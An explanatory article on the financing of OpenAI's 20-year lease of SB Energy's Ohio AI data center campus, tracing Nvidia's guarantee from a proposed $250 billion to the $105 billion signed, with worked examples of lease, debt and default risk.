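# Nvidia's guarantee behind OpenAI's Ohio data center lease, from $250 billion proposed to $105 billion signed

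## The campus, the companies and how a leased data center is paid for

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned complex of AI data centers in Pike County, southern Ohio. OpenAI has agreed to lease all of it for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls. Nvidia will supply the chips and has also given a guarantee, which is a promise to pay if someone else does not. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee*, but that plan never became a contract. On August 17 it signed a narrower promise about what the property will be worth if OpenAI stops paying, capped at $105 billion, as Hong reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). The signed guarantee covers 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts of computing load planned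 for the campus.

In mid-November 2026 the campus still existed mostly as permit applications. SB Energy was starting to grade a limited area and expected to begin building the first phase before the end of the year (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

### The site and the companies

PORTS is named after the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the US government enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001. The plant is near Piketon, about 70 miles south of Columbus. The Department of Energy owns the 3,700-acre site and is still cleaning up the contamination. The site appeals to data center developers partly because high-voltage power lines already run to it (Insurance Journal, *SoftBank's Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project*, 2026).

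Most of the project will be built next to this federal land, although officials presented it in March 2026 as a reuse of that land. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help with federal permits, described about 2,700 acres of private land beside the government's property. The company has since told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings on private land (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*).

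SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data centers, is new to this business. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought a data center engineering firm, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). In June 2026 it operated about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas. It had two smaller data center projects under construction and none in operation.

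OpenAI is the only tenant. On the day of the signing, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it will start paying "only as completed capacity becomes available for lease." It plans to pay from revenue, cash flow and new capital from investors. Each building has its own lease with an OpenAI affiliate, so the 20-year commitment consists of separate leases that start as the buildings open.

The companies also own stakes in one another. SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and earlier in 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy. Nvidia, which had already invested $30 billion in OpenAI, announced in August that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. That sum has since doubled. According to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the registration documents SB Energy filed on November 19, Nvidia will buy $1.5 billion of shares alongside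 the company's initial public offering (IPO) and pay another $1.5 billion under a prepaid forward, a contract in which the buyer pays now and receives the shares later. Nvidia makes these investments whatever happens to OpenAI, but it pays under the separate $105 billion guarantee only if OpenAI fails.

### Capacity and timetable

The 10-gigawatt and 8-gigawatt figures given for the campus are both right. SoftBank and SB Energy plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, which "results in 8 IT-GW of AI factory capacity" (NVIDIA, 2026). An IT-gigawatt is a gigawatt available to the computers. The second figure is smaller because cooling equipment and electrical losses also use power. One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes.

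SB Energy's filing lists 17 buildings with a combined computing load of 8,024 megawatts, split into a group of nine (4,248 megawatts) and a group of eight (3,776 megawatts). Both groups average exactly 472 megawatts per building, so the plan appears to use one standard design throughout. The load of the group of nine matches the 4.25 IT-gigawatts that Nvidia has backed. Nvidia may choose to back the other eight buildings later.

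OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032. The Korean article *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026) reports that the rest of the guaranteed capacity should follow in stages until 2030, and that 4.25 gigawatts is enough for about 1.5 million Nvidia processors. The first phase is easier to power than the later ones because it can run largely on the existing network of AEP Ohio, the local electric utility. The later phases need new power plants and transmission lines.

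Most of the public money also goes to power. According to the Department of Energy (2026), at least 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts will come from natural gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plants under a US-Japan trade agreement. The department says SB Energy has committed to pay another $4.2 billion for transmission lines and substations. It ties the Japanese money to the gas plants alone, although Tom's Hardware described that money as paying for the lines too. SB Energy does not expect to own the gas plants. A separate SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and Latitude Media found that they had neither financing nor construction contracts in early September.

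In late September the federal Permitting Council, which tracks large projects, recorded a delay to a permit that SB Energy needs from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill streams and wetlands. The company had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site. Its applications to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency originally covered more than 1,000 acres and now cover fewer than 500. SB Energy told Forster that it had several reasons for dropping the land and that it still plans 10 gigawatts, since "not all projects are in this permit application." That is plausible, given that Salley counted only six large data center buildings in one cluster of the filings and a single gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts. It also means much of the campus has yet to enter the permitting process. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses power plants in the state, will hold a public hearing on a proposed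 plant in Pike County on December 10, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026).

None of this yet rules out a 2028 opening for the first phase, but it leaves little slack. SB Energy held a groundbreaking ceremony with cabinet members on March 20, but more than five months later it was still telling investors that construction of the campus had not begun.

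### What the $500 billion includes

The usually cited cost of the whole project is $500 billion. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, gave that figure at the March ceremony for the initial investment, including outside money, and expected the total to reach $1.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank's Son Unveils AI Data Center Project in Ohio*. In June, the news site The Information reported a cost of at least $500 billion. That estimate was based on current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs, according to Dey (2026), *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*.

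The $500 billion includes the computers, which account for most of it. Nvidia has told its investors to expect total spending of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $400 billion to $480 billion for 8 gigawatts. SB Energy plans to spend far less. Quartr's summary puts its spending at about $173 billion over roughly six years for all its contracted data centers, which total 8.8 IT-gigawatts. That is a little under $20 billion per IT-gigawatt, or about $157 billion for the Ohio campus if the cost is even across sites. In July, Nvidia was separately discussing financing for chips that could have reached $350 billion. Adding that to the $157 billion gives just over $500 billion. Estimates this rough would not normally match so closely, but they suggest that perhaps a third of the money is for the buildings and their electrical systems, and the rest is for the equipment inside.

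The industry calls the smaller part "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, without the computers. SB Energy pays for this part, up to and including the racks that hold the servers. OpenAI has to supply the servers and chips and arrange financing for them. Nvidia's guarantee supports only land, power and shell.

It makes sense to finance the building and the chips separately. A building and its grid connection can earn rent for decades, so a lender can wait 20 years to be repaid. Chips age much faster, so anyone who lends against them needs to be repaid before the next set makes them obsolete. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the Ohio site as a place where OpenAI can install "each new generation" of hardware, which implies several sets of chips within a single lease. If OpenAI left, it could take the computers, but the landlord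 would still have a building that another company might want.

### From equity to rent

To pay for a building, a landlord in SB Energy's position first puts in some of its own money, then borrows the rest, builds, and repays the lenders out of the rent.

SB Energy's own money in the project is the equity, which carries the most risk because lenders have first claim on whatever the project earns. In August SB Energy and its backers had not settled how much equity the Ohio campus would have, but it might come from the company's IPO and from SoftBank directly, according to people who spoke to Rooprai and Bautzer for *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The IPO has taken longer than planned. SB Energy filed for it around the start of September, hoping to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, and was later considering a date in December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy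 Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Even $7 billion is small beside a $157 billion building program, so most of the money will have to be debt.

The same people expected project finance loans, and possibly bonds, to follow once the equity was in place. In project finance, the lender relies on one project's income for repayment, in this case OpenAI's rent, rather than on the owner's wider finances.

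At SB Energy's average cost, a 472-megawatt building, for example, costs about $9 billion to build. The company values its signed data center contracts at about $430 billion, or roughly $23 billion for a building of that size. That is a little over $1.1 billion a year if the rent is level for 20 years. These figures are averages over three campuses and assume that SB Energy delivers everything it has contracted to build. In this example, the landlord puts in $2 billion of equity and borrows $7 billion.

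The first $7 billion is a construction loan. The lender pays it out in installments as the work goes on and wants it back soon after the building is finished. Until then there is no rent, so the lender has to worry about delays and cost overruns as well as about the tenant. Once the building is open and OpenAI is paying rent, the landlord repays the construction lender through a long-term refinancing, either a new loan or bonds that run for much longer. From then on the rent covers the running costs, the interest and part of the debt each year, and the landlord keeps the rest as profit. Before lending, the construction lender therefore has to believe that the building will be finished and that somebody will be willing to refinance the loan.

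That willingness depends heavily on a credit rating, the grade that an agency such as Moody's or S&P gives a borrower for how likely it is to repay. A rating of at least BBB- from S&P or Baa3 from Moody's counts as investment grade, and many lenders and bond buyers accept nothing lower. When a building has only one tenant, they look hardest at that tenant's rating, because its rent repays them. OpenAI does not have an investment-grade rating.

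A guarantee from a stronger company can fill the gap, and it can take different forms. With a lease-payment guarantee, the guarantor pays the rent if the tenant doesn't. If OpenAI stopped paying rent on the building above, the guarantor would owe the landlord $1.1 billion a year. With a residual value guarantee, the guarantor promises that the leased property will be worth at least a set amount, called the guaranteed minimum value. Suppose that amount is $7 billion, enough to repay the debt, and OpenAI defaults. If the landlord can recover only $5 billion from a new tenant or a buyer, the guarantor pays the missing $2 billion. If the landlord can recover $8 billion, the guarantor pays nothing, even though OpenAI has defaulted on every remaining year of its lease.

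## The July 2026 proposal to guarantee $250 billion

Nvidia's part in the Ohio lease became public on June 9, 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to rent the whole campus. Two people with direct knowledge of the talks expected Nvidia to guarantee both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing, according to Dey. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet* described this as a promise to back the payments, on a scale new to Nvidia. Neither account gave a dollar figure for the guarantees. Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* said Nvidia had already agreed to them, but the other accounts mention only talks.

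In October 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing some of OpenAI's loans, which could have made it liable for billions of dollars, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia Stock Tests Investor Nerves as It Considers Guaranteeing OpenAI Loans*.

On Sunday, July 26, the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the site. OpenAI had been in advanced talks for several weeks, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who was involved in deciding which company would get the power. These details come from a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

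No company confirmed the plan. Reuters could not verify the report, and Nvidia, OpenAI and the Commerce Department did not respond to its questions. By Monday, Bloomberg was also reporting the plan, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The companies had signed nothing, and nobody had disclosed what Nvidia would charge for the guarantee, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing*. Tom's Hardware warned that the arrangement could still collapse.

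### Why the two sums exceed the cost of the project

The Journal's sources said the $250 billion would cover the data center lease and the debt behind it, but not the chips. Nvidia was separately discussing how to finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, Nvidia would help arrange this financing rather than guarantee it outright.

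The two sums total $600 billion, while the Journal put the whole project, including chips, at more than $500 billion. None of the reports explains the difference. Some of it may come from loose wording, since "more than" gives only a minimum and "up to" only a maximum. The figures may also be based on 10 gigawatts of computing instead of 8. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the top of Nvidia's range, 10 gigawatts would cost $600 billion.

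The $250 billion more likely referred to rent than to construction costs. Based on averages SB Energy disclosed later, OpenAI would pay about $390 billion in rent over 20 years for buildings that cost about $157 billion. A company could therefore guarantee $250 billion of rent on buildings that cost much less. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) instead treated the $250 billion as roughly the price of the campus without chips, which the chips would more than double. That reading doesn't fit well with SB Energy's figures, but the reports don't settle the question.

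### How a guarantee of the rent would have worked

If OpenAI stopped paying rent in the fifth year of its lease on the 472-megawatt building from the previous section, SB Energy would claim the missing rent, about $1.1 billion a year, from Nvidia. Nvidia would pay it as it fell due, and SB Energy would pass part of the money on to its lenders. If the building's $7 billion of debt ran for 20 years at 6% interest, the lenders would need about $610 million a year, which the rent would cover. They wouldn't have to seize the building or look for a new tenant. They can therefore lend on the strength of Nvidia's credit even if they have doubts about OpenAI, which has no investment-grade rating.

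Nvidia would then be paying for a data center that somebody else had stopped using. It has given smaller guarantees of this kind, with terms that limit its losses. Its exposure shrinks as its partners pay their rent. In the first guarantee, which Nvidia disclosed in late 2025, it capped its liability at $860 million and had $470 million in escrow, money held by a third party to meet a claim. The tenant had also contracted to sell the building's computing capacity. If the escrow and that contract fell short, Nvidia could take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. Tom's Hardware, which described these terms, saw no obvious equivalent to either option at a campus as large as the one in Ohio.

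In its filing for the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia put its maximum exposure at $3.5 billion across all its guarantees of partners' leases. Tom's Hardware calculated that the proposed Ohio guarantee would be about 71 times as large. On SB Energy's later figures, rent for the whole finished campus would have come to almost $20 billion a year. If OpenAI had defaulted on all of it and no new tenant had arrived, Nvidia's payments would have reached $250 billion after nearly 13 years, assuming that figure was a cap.

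### Rent, debt or a loan

News outlets disagreed about what Nvidia would be guaranteeing. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) referred to OpenAI's "lease and construction commitments", though the article's summary called the promise a lease guarantee. The headline *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) called it debt, and SiliconANGLE called it a loan for OpenAI. Whom Nvidia would owe, and when, depends on which type of obligation it guarantees.

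If Nvidia guarantees the rent, its obligation is to the landlord and begins only once the building has opened. If SB Energy ran out of money halfway through construction, OpenAI would owe no rent, so Nvidia would owe nothing either, and the construction lender would be left with an unfinished building.

If Nvidia guarantees the debt, it has to pay the lenders when SB Energy fails to. That could happen during construction, before OpenAI owes anything. The lenders might also be able to demand the whole $7 billion at once, whereas a landlord would normally collect the rent year by year. But the total would probably be smaller, because the lenders are owed only $7 billion plus interest, while rent on the example building comes to about $23 billion over 20 years.

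In Ohio, SB Energy borrows the money and OpenAI rents the data center, so "a loan for OpenAI" is the least accurate description of the proposal. Nvidia would not have lent anything under the guarantee either. According to Axios, the Journal expected Nvidia's backing to let the developer "raise debt at more favorable terms." OpenAI would benefit indirectly, because a landlord that borrows cheaply can charge less rent.

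The Information in June and the Journal in July gave the fullest accounts, and both reported that Nvidia would support the lease and the developer's financing. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compared Nvidia to a parent who cosigns the lease on a first apartment because the landlord doesn't trust the tenant. The comparison fits the rent but not the developer's debt, since a parent doesn't usually promise to repay the landlord's mortgage. No report split the $250 billion between rent and debt. Adding the two together would count some of the same money twice, because the rent repays the debt.

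### The market reaction

Nvidia's shares fell 5% on Monday, July 27, from Friday's close of $206.84 to $196.51. The drop took about $250 billion off the company's market value, coincidentally the same amount as the proposed guarantee. Apple replaced Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*.

Bond investors were nervous too. Credit default swaps work like insurance against a company failing to repay its bonds. The price of a five-year swap on Nvidia rose by about 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) during the day, to a record of about 82. At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt cost about $82,000 a year, as 龙 explained in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. It was the largest rise within a day since the swaps began trading actively in November 2025. Investors still considered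 Nvidia far safer than the software and cloud company Oracle, whose swaps cost 215 basis points.

The reported guarantee was probably a large part of the reason, but not all of it. Late on Friday, Nvidia had also announced an AI initiative with the South Korean group SK that it valued at more than $500 billion. On Monday it announced a partnership with the AI company Safe Superintelligence, reportedly worth $5 billion. Investors were reacting to all of this news at once, and many objected more generally to Nvidia financing its own customers. Swaps on Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom had also recently reached record prices.

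Timing is another reason for caution. Nvidia's swaps cost around 40 basis points at the start of July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. If they rose by 14 basis points on July 27 to reach 82, they were already near 68, so about two-thirds of the month's increase came before the first trading day after the Journal's report.

Morningstar's *Nvidia* said the shares had presumably fallen because of the report, but kept its estimate of their fair value at $280. Morningstar saw the proposal as a much larger version of deals Nvidia had already made with small cloud companies, which shared some of their revenue with Nvidia in return for cheaper financing. It expected such guarantees to help Nvidia sell more equipment.

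### The cut to under $120 billion

On August 14 the Journal reported that Nvidia had reduced the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion. The guarantee would at first cover only about half of the 10-gigawatt site, and Nvidia would decide later whether to cover the rest. OpenAI was still negotiating a binding lease for the whole campus.

According to the Journal, Nvidia made the change to address investors' concerns about how much risk it was taking on. The Next Web concluded that Nvidia changed the amount because its share price had moved, since nothing about the campus had changed in three weeks. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the order of events, and the swap market had already calmed by the time the Journal reported the cut. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, also thought the risk had been making investors very nervous. He told Patrizio (2026), in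 *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far."

Patrizio also suggested that the cut might hint at a lack of confidence in OpenAI, but the reported terms offer little support for this. The guarantee shrank mainly because it covered fewer buildings, while the amount per gigawatt hardly changed. Nvidia also kept the option of backing the second half. An earlier Nvidia plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, announced in September 2025, did stall after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts.

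The Journal expected the companies to sign as early as that weekend. They signed on Monday, August 17, with Nvidia's liability capped at $105 billion.

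## Why OpenAI's own promise to pay was not enough

SB Energy made Nvidia's guarantee a condition of the whole deal. In the opening recitals of the guarantee contract, the SB Energy company that is the landlord agrees to lease its building to OpenAI "if and only if" Nvidia provides the guarantee. A sister company that will buy the electricity set the same condition for its power supply agreement and its commitment to get new transmission lines finished.

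The tenant of each building is an OpenAI affiliate that may own little besides the lease, so the affiliate's parent has guaranteed all of its obligations. Nvidia removed the parent's name from the published contract, but the parent is almost certainly part of OpenAI. Nvidia's guarantee adds to the parent's. The parent's guarantee is useful if OpenAI is financially healthy and tries to abandon one building. It helps much less if OpenAI runs out of money, because the parent would then probably fail along with the affiliate.

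Two of the conditions that can also end Nvidia's guarantee early concern credit ratings. The guarantee can end if OpenAI reaches a certain rating, or if OpenAI supplies a guarantee from a bank, or the equivalent from an insurer, with a high enough rating. Nvidia redacted both thresholds. Still, the conditions suggest that SB Energy found OpenAI's credit lacking, and it seems that SB Energy would accept OpenAI's promise alone if its rating were high enough.

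### OpenAI's credit in late 2026

OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating and wants one. In September, bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for both companies to get one quickly, Rao reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026). They were aiming for BBB- so that insurers, banks and other cautious investors could buy the companies' bonds, 鲍 wrote in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. Even with that rating, lenders might still have doubts. SpaceX issued bonds over the summer, and investors soon demanded a wider spread on them than their rating implied.

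When SB Energy signed in August, OpenAI's latest results were for the second quarter, with revenue of $6.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, but the loss grew to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI was spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 a quarter earlier. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, as 金融界 noted in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion. A lender can't tell from either loss figure how fast OpenAI is using up its cash, since operating losses and cash spending can differ a lot.

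OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. The company ended September with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at its pace at the time. This was more than four times the quarter's $10 billion because annualized revenue reflects the latest sales. At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, 20% less than the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connected the stall to OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

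Two flat months are weak evidence about a 20-year lease, but a lender's view of whether OpenAI can afford the rent depends heavily on how much growth the lender expects. Based on SB Energy's averages, rent for the finished Ohio campus would be almost $20 billion a year. That is about 40% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue, and servers would be extra. If revenue grew 30% a year until 2032, when the campus is due to be complete, the same rent would be only about 8% of revenue.

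The landlord would also be competing with OpenAI's other suppliers for that revenue. In the spring, The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* put the company's computing commitments at $600 billion. The Ohio lease, which would cost OpenAI roughly $390 billion over 20 years, came later. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was worried about the contracts already under discussion. According to Quartz (2026), she told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to honor future contracts if its revenue didn't grow faster. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait."

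Oracle's dependence on OpenAI has contributed to a cut in its credit rating. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion of business that Oracle's customers have contracted for. In July S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. S&P was also worried about Oracle's own spending. But Oracle makes more than $20 billion a year in operating profit from an established software business. SB Energy has never operated a data center and would have much less to fall back on if OpenAI stopped paying.

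The best argument for trusting OpenAI's promise is its high valuation. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that price it could pay a year's rent on the whole campus by selling a stake of less than 2%. But the valuation would probably collapse in just the circumstances in which OpenAI couldn't pay. SoftBank had already had to cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value them, as 董 reported. By December OpenAI was also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target, according to Landymore.

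On the day of the signing, Nvidia argued in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that many AI labs grow too quickly for their finances and credit records to keep up. According to Nvidia, a lab can have plenty of customers and rising revenue but still lack the decades of contracts or the investment-grade credit it needs to secure a site.

Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and it raised $81 billion in its November IPO. Wall Street still expected agencies to rate its debt BB, which is below investment grade, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). A small startup that uses AI to rate borrowers placed Anthropic within investment grade but OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). Fast growth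 and a short history are evidently a problem even for a lab that is almost profitable. OpenAI has that problem and is also losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

### Why 20 years makes the problem worse

SB Energy needs OpenAI to keep paying for 20 years, while a supplier that expects payment next month needs it to survive only until then. A risk of default that looks modest in any one year becomes large over 20 years.

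Suppose, for illustration, that a tenant has a 4% chance of defaulting each year. Its chance of getting through 20 years without a default is 0.96^20, or about 44%, so its chance of defaulting at least once is about 56%. For a much stronger company with a 0.1% yearly chance of default, the 20-year chance is about 2%.

| Chance of default each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
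| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

The 4% is in the range for weak borrowers, though it is not an estimate for OpenAI. In S&P's default studies, roughly 3% of companies rated B, well below investment grade, have defaulted within a year and about a quarter within ten years. For companies rated BBB, the figures are under 0.2% and about 3%. The ten-year figure for B-rated companies is lower than the 34% in the table because weak companies that survive their first few years tend to become safer, so the simple calculation probably overstates the risk late in the lease. The gap between the two ratings is still large enough to explain why a landlord would treat the two kinds of tenant differently.

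By the same arithmetic, a guarantee from a separate company is worth much more than one from the tenant's parent. If the affiliate and its parent always fail together, a guarantee from the parent leaves the chance that both promises fail at 56%. If the guarantor is instead a separate company with a 2% chance of failing, that chance is at most 2%, and about 1% if the two companies' fortunes are unrelated. Nvidia's fortunes are related to OpenAI's, so the true figure would lie between 1% and 2%. Nvidia has also promised less than the full rent, so SB Energy could lose money even if Nvidia paid everything it owed.

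A bankrupt company can keep a lease if it catches up on the rent, and OpenAI might well want to keep its newest data centers. If it gave up the lease, US bankruptcy law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. For the 472-megawatt building used as an example earlier, that is about $3.5 billion, which is half of the $7 billion debt and much less than the $23 billion in rent promised over 20 years. The landlord would also have to share whatever was left of the company with OpenAI's other unsecured creditors.

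### Why not a bank, Microsoft or SoftBank

The contract would let a bank or an insurer replace Nvidia as guarantor, so SB Energy evidently doesn't object to either. The size of the guarantee is one obstacle to using a bank. US national banks generally can't commit more than 15% of their capital to a single borrower without collateral. To guarantee $105 billion alone, a bank would need $700 billion of capital, more than any American bank has.

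A group of banks could divide the guarantee among themselves, but they would still have to charge for it. If the yearly chance of default is again 4%, and a default would cost the guarantors half of the covered amount, their expected loss would be 2% a year, or $2.1 billion on $105 billion. Rent on the buildings that Nvidia has backed is a little over $10 billion a year, based on SB Energy's averages, so a fee that only covered the expected loss would add about a fifth to OpenAI's rent costs. An insurer would face much the same calculation.

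Microsoft has the money to guarantee the lease, owns part of OpenAI, and could use the buildings itself if OpenAI left. But it rents computing to other companies and had been interested in the Ohio power for its own use. A guarantee would have meant taking on a very large risk to help OpenAI rent from somebody else. This is a guess about Microsoft's motives, since no report indicates that anyone asked it for a guarantee.

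SoftBank has a stronger motive, since it controls the landlord and owns a large stake in OpenAI. But that stake would also make its guarantee weakest when SB Energy needed it, because if OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose much of its investment just as the claims arrived. SoftBank's shares fell 10% in April, more than Oracle's, on the report that OpenAI had missed its targets, according to The Next Web. Lenders who were nervous about lending $10 billion against OpenAI shares would probably not have been much reassured by a SoftBank guarantee of ten times that amount.

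Nvidia can accept a lower fee than a bank because it also makes money on the equipment inside the buildings. It may still be charging something. Nvidia gave the guarantee in return for commitments in a separate letter agreement, which it hasn't published. It took a share of revenue in its earlier arrangements with small cloud companies, according to Morningstar.

### What Nvidia stands to sell

OpenAI and SB Energy have agreed to use only Nvidia's computing equipment at the site for 20 years. Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment each time OpenAI fills the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts with a new generation. With about 1.5 million processors per generation, that is $100,000 to $133,000 per processor, including networking and other surrounding hardware. Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as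 it beats expectations*, 2026), so one generation in Ohio would equal four to six months of the company's current data center sales.

In *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, Burke (2026) regards the whole deal as a purchase of exclusivity. OpenAI had been trying to depend less on Nvidia. It agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, in a deal that could also give OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, and ordered roughly 10 gigawatts of custom chips designed with Broadcom. Neither AMD nor Broadcom can now sell to OpenAI's largest planned campus. Burke thinks Nvidia won this exclusivity through its credit, which AMD and Broadcom have not matched with guarantees on this scale.

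Burke estimated that the guarantee would expose Nvidia to losses of $42 billion to $85 billion, so one generation of sales would bring in two to five times the amount at risk. The actual cap is $105 billion, so one generation's revenue would be only 1.4 to 1.9 times the most Nvidia could lose. If Nvidia kept half of that revenue as profit, it would earn $75 billion to $100 billion, which is less than the cap.

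The deal could still make commercial sense for Nvidia, since it is unlikely to pay the full amount. With the illustrative 56% chance of default and a loss of half the cap, its expected loss would be about $29 billion. That is probably too high, because Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia should weigh this loss against only the profit on sales it would have lost without the guarantee. On these assumptions, it would come out ahead on average if such sales made up 30% to 40% of a single generation.

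It is hard to tell whether they do. OpenAI buys a lot from Nvidia anyway, with existing and planned commitments of about 12 gigawatts, including the guaranteed part of Ohio. It could also put its AMD and Broadcom chips in other buildings, and then the exclusivity would affect where OpenAI installs each company's chips more than how many it buys. The exclusivity is worth much more if sites with enough power are scarce, as Nvidia believes they are. Nvidia compares the guarantee to how it reserves scarce memory and chip packaging, and it expects sales to OpenAI of about $600 billion through 2030 across all sites.

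Nvidia's sales of later generations of chips are less certain than its first sale. OpenAI has to put Nvidia equipment in the buildings, but the published terms don't oblige it to buy a particular amount or to upgrade on a schedule. If OpenAI ran short of money, it would probably keep its old chips longer, and it would also be more likely to default. Nvidia's best protection is that it will sell the first set of equipment for a building at around the time its guarantee of that building takes effect, so it should have made one large sale before it faces much risk of paying. That protection is weaker if Nvidia also finances the chips.

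### Whether Nvidia could find another tenant

Nvidia also argues that it could find another tenant to replace OpenAI. Cloud companies, businesses and other AI labs already run their software on its chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a new tenant could use the site without rewriting all its software. A bank responsible for an empty data center would have no comparable list of customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, estimated that the major AI labs will account for only about 15% of its data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Most of Nvidia's business therefore comes from other kinds of customer, although few of them could fill even one 472-megawatt building.

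How much Nvidia would have to pay depends largely on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to rivals, those rivals would need more computing power. Anthropic already earns more than OpenAI, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all spoke to the US commerce secretary about the Ohio power before OpenAI got it. Nvidia could then probably find a tenant for a finished building with a working grid connection, and might pay little or nothing.

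But OpenAI is so large that its failure would put a lot of other data center space on the market. Oracle would be left with data centers it had built for OpenAI and no income from them, as S&P warned when it lowered Oracle's rating. Oracle and OpenAI's other landlords would seek new tenants at the same time as SB Energy, and rents would fall even if demand for AI held up.

If demand for AI itself had fallen, the Ohio buildings would be much harder to fill, and Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. Investors seem to expect OpenAI, its landlords and its suppliers to suffer together. On the April report about OpenAI's missed targets, shares in Oracle fell 7.7% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, fell 7.4%. Chip makers' shares fell too. However, one day of trading can't show what would happen in a real default.

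The exclusivity could make a replacement tenant harder to find. It runs for 20 years from the start of the lease, so it may well bind the next tenant too. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic uses Google's as well as Nvidia's. Either company might want the Ohio buildings and power but not an obligation to fill the buildings with Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia could presumably waive the restriction to attract them, but it would lose the future sales that made the guarantee worth giving.

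## The contract signed in August 2026, capped at $105 billion

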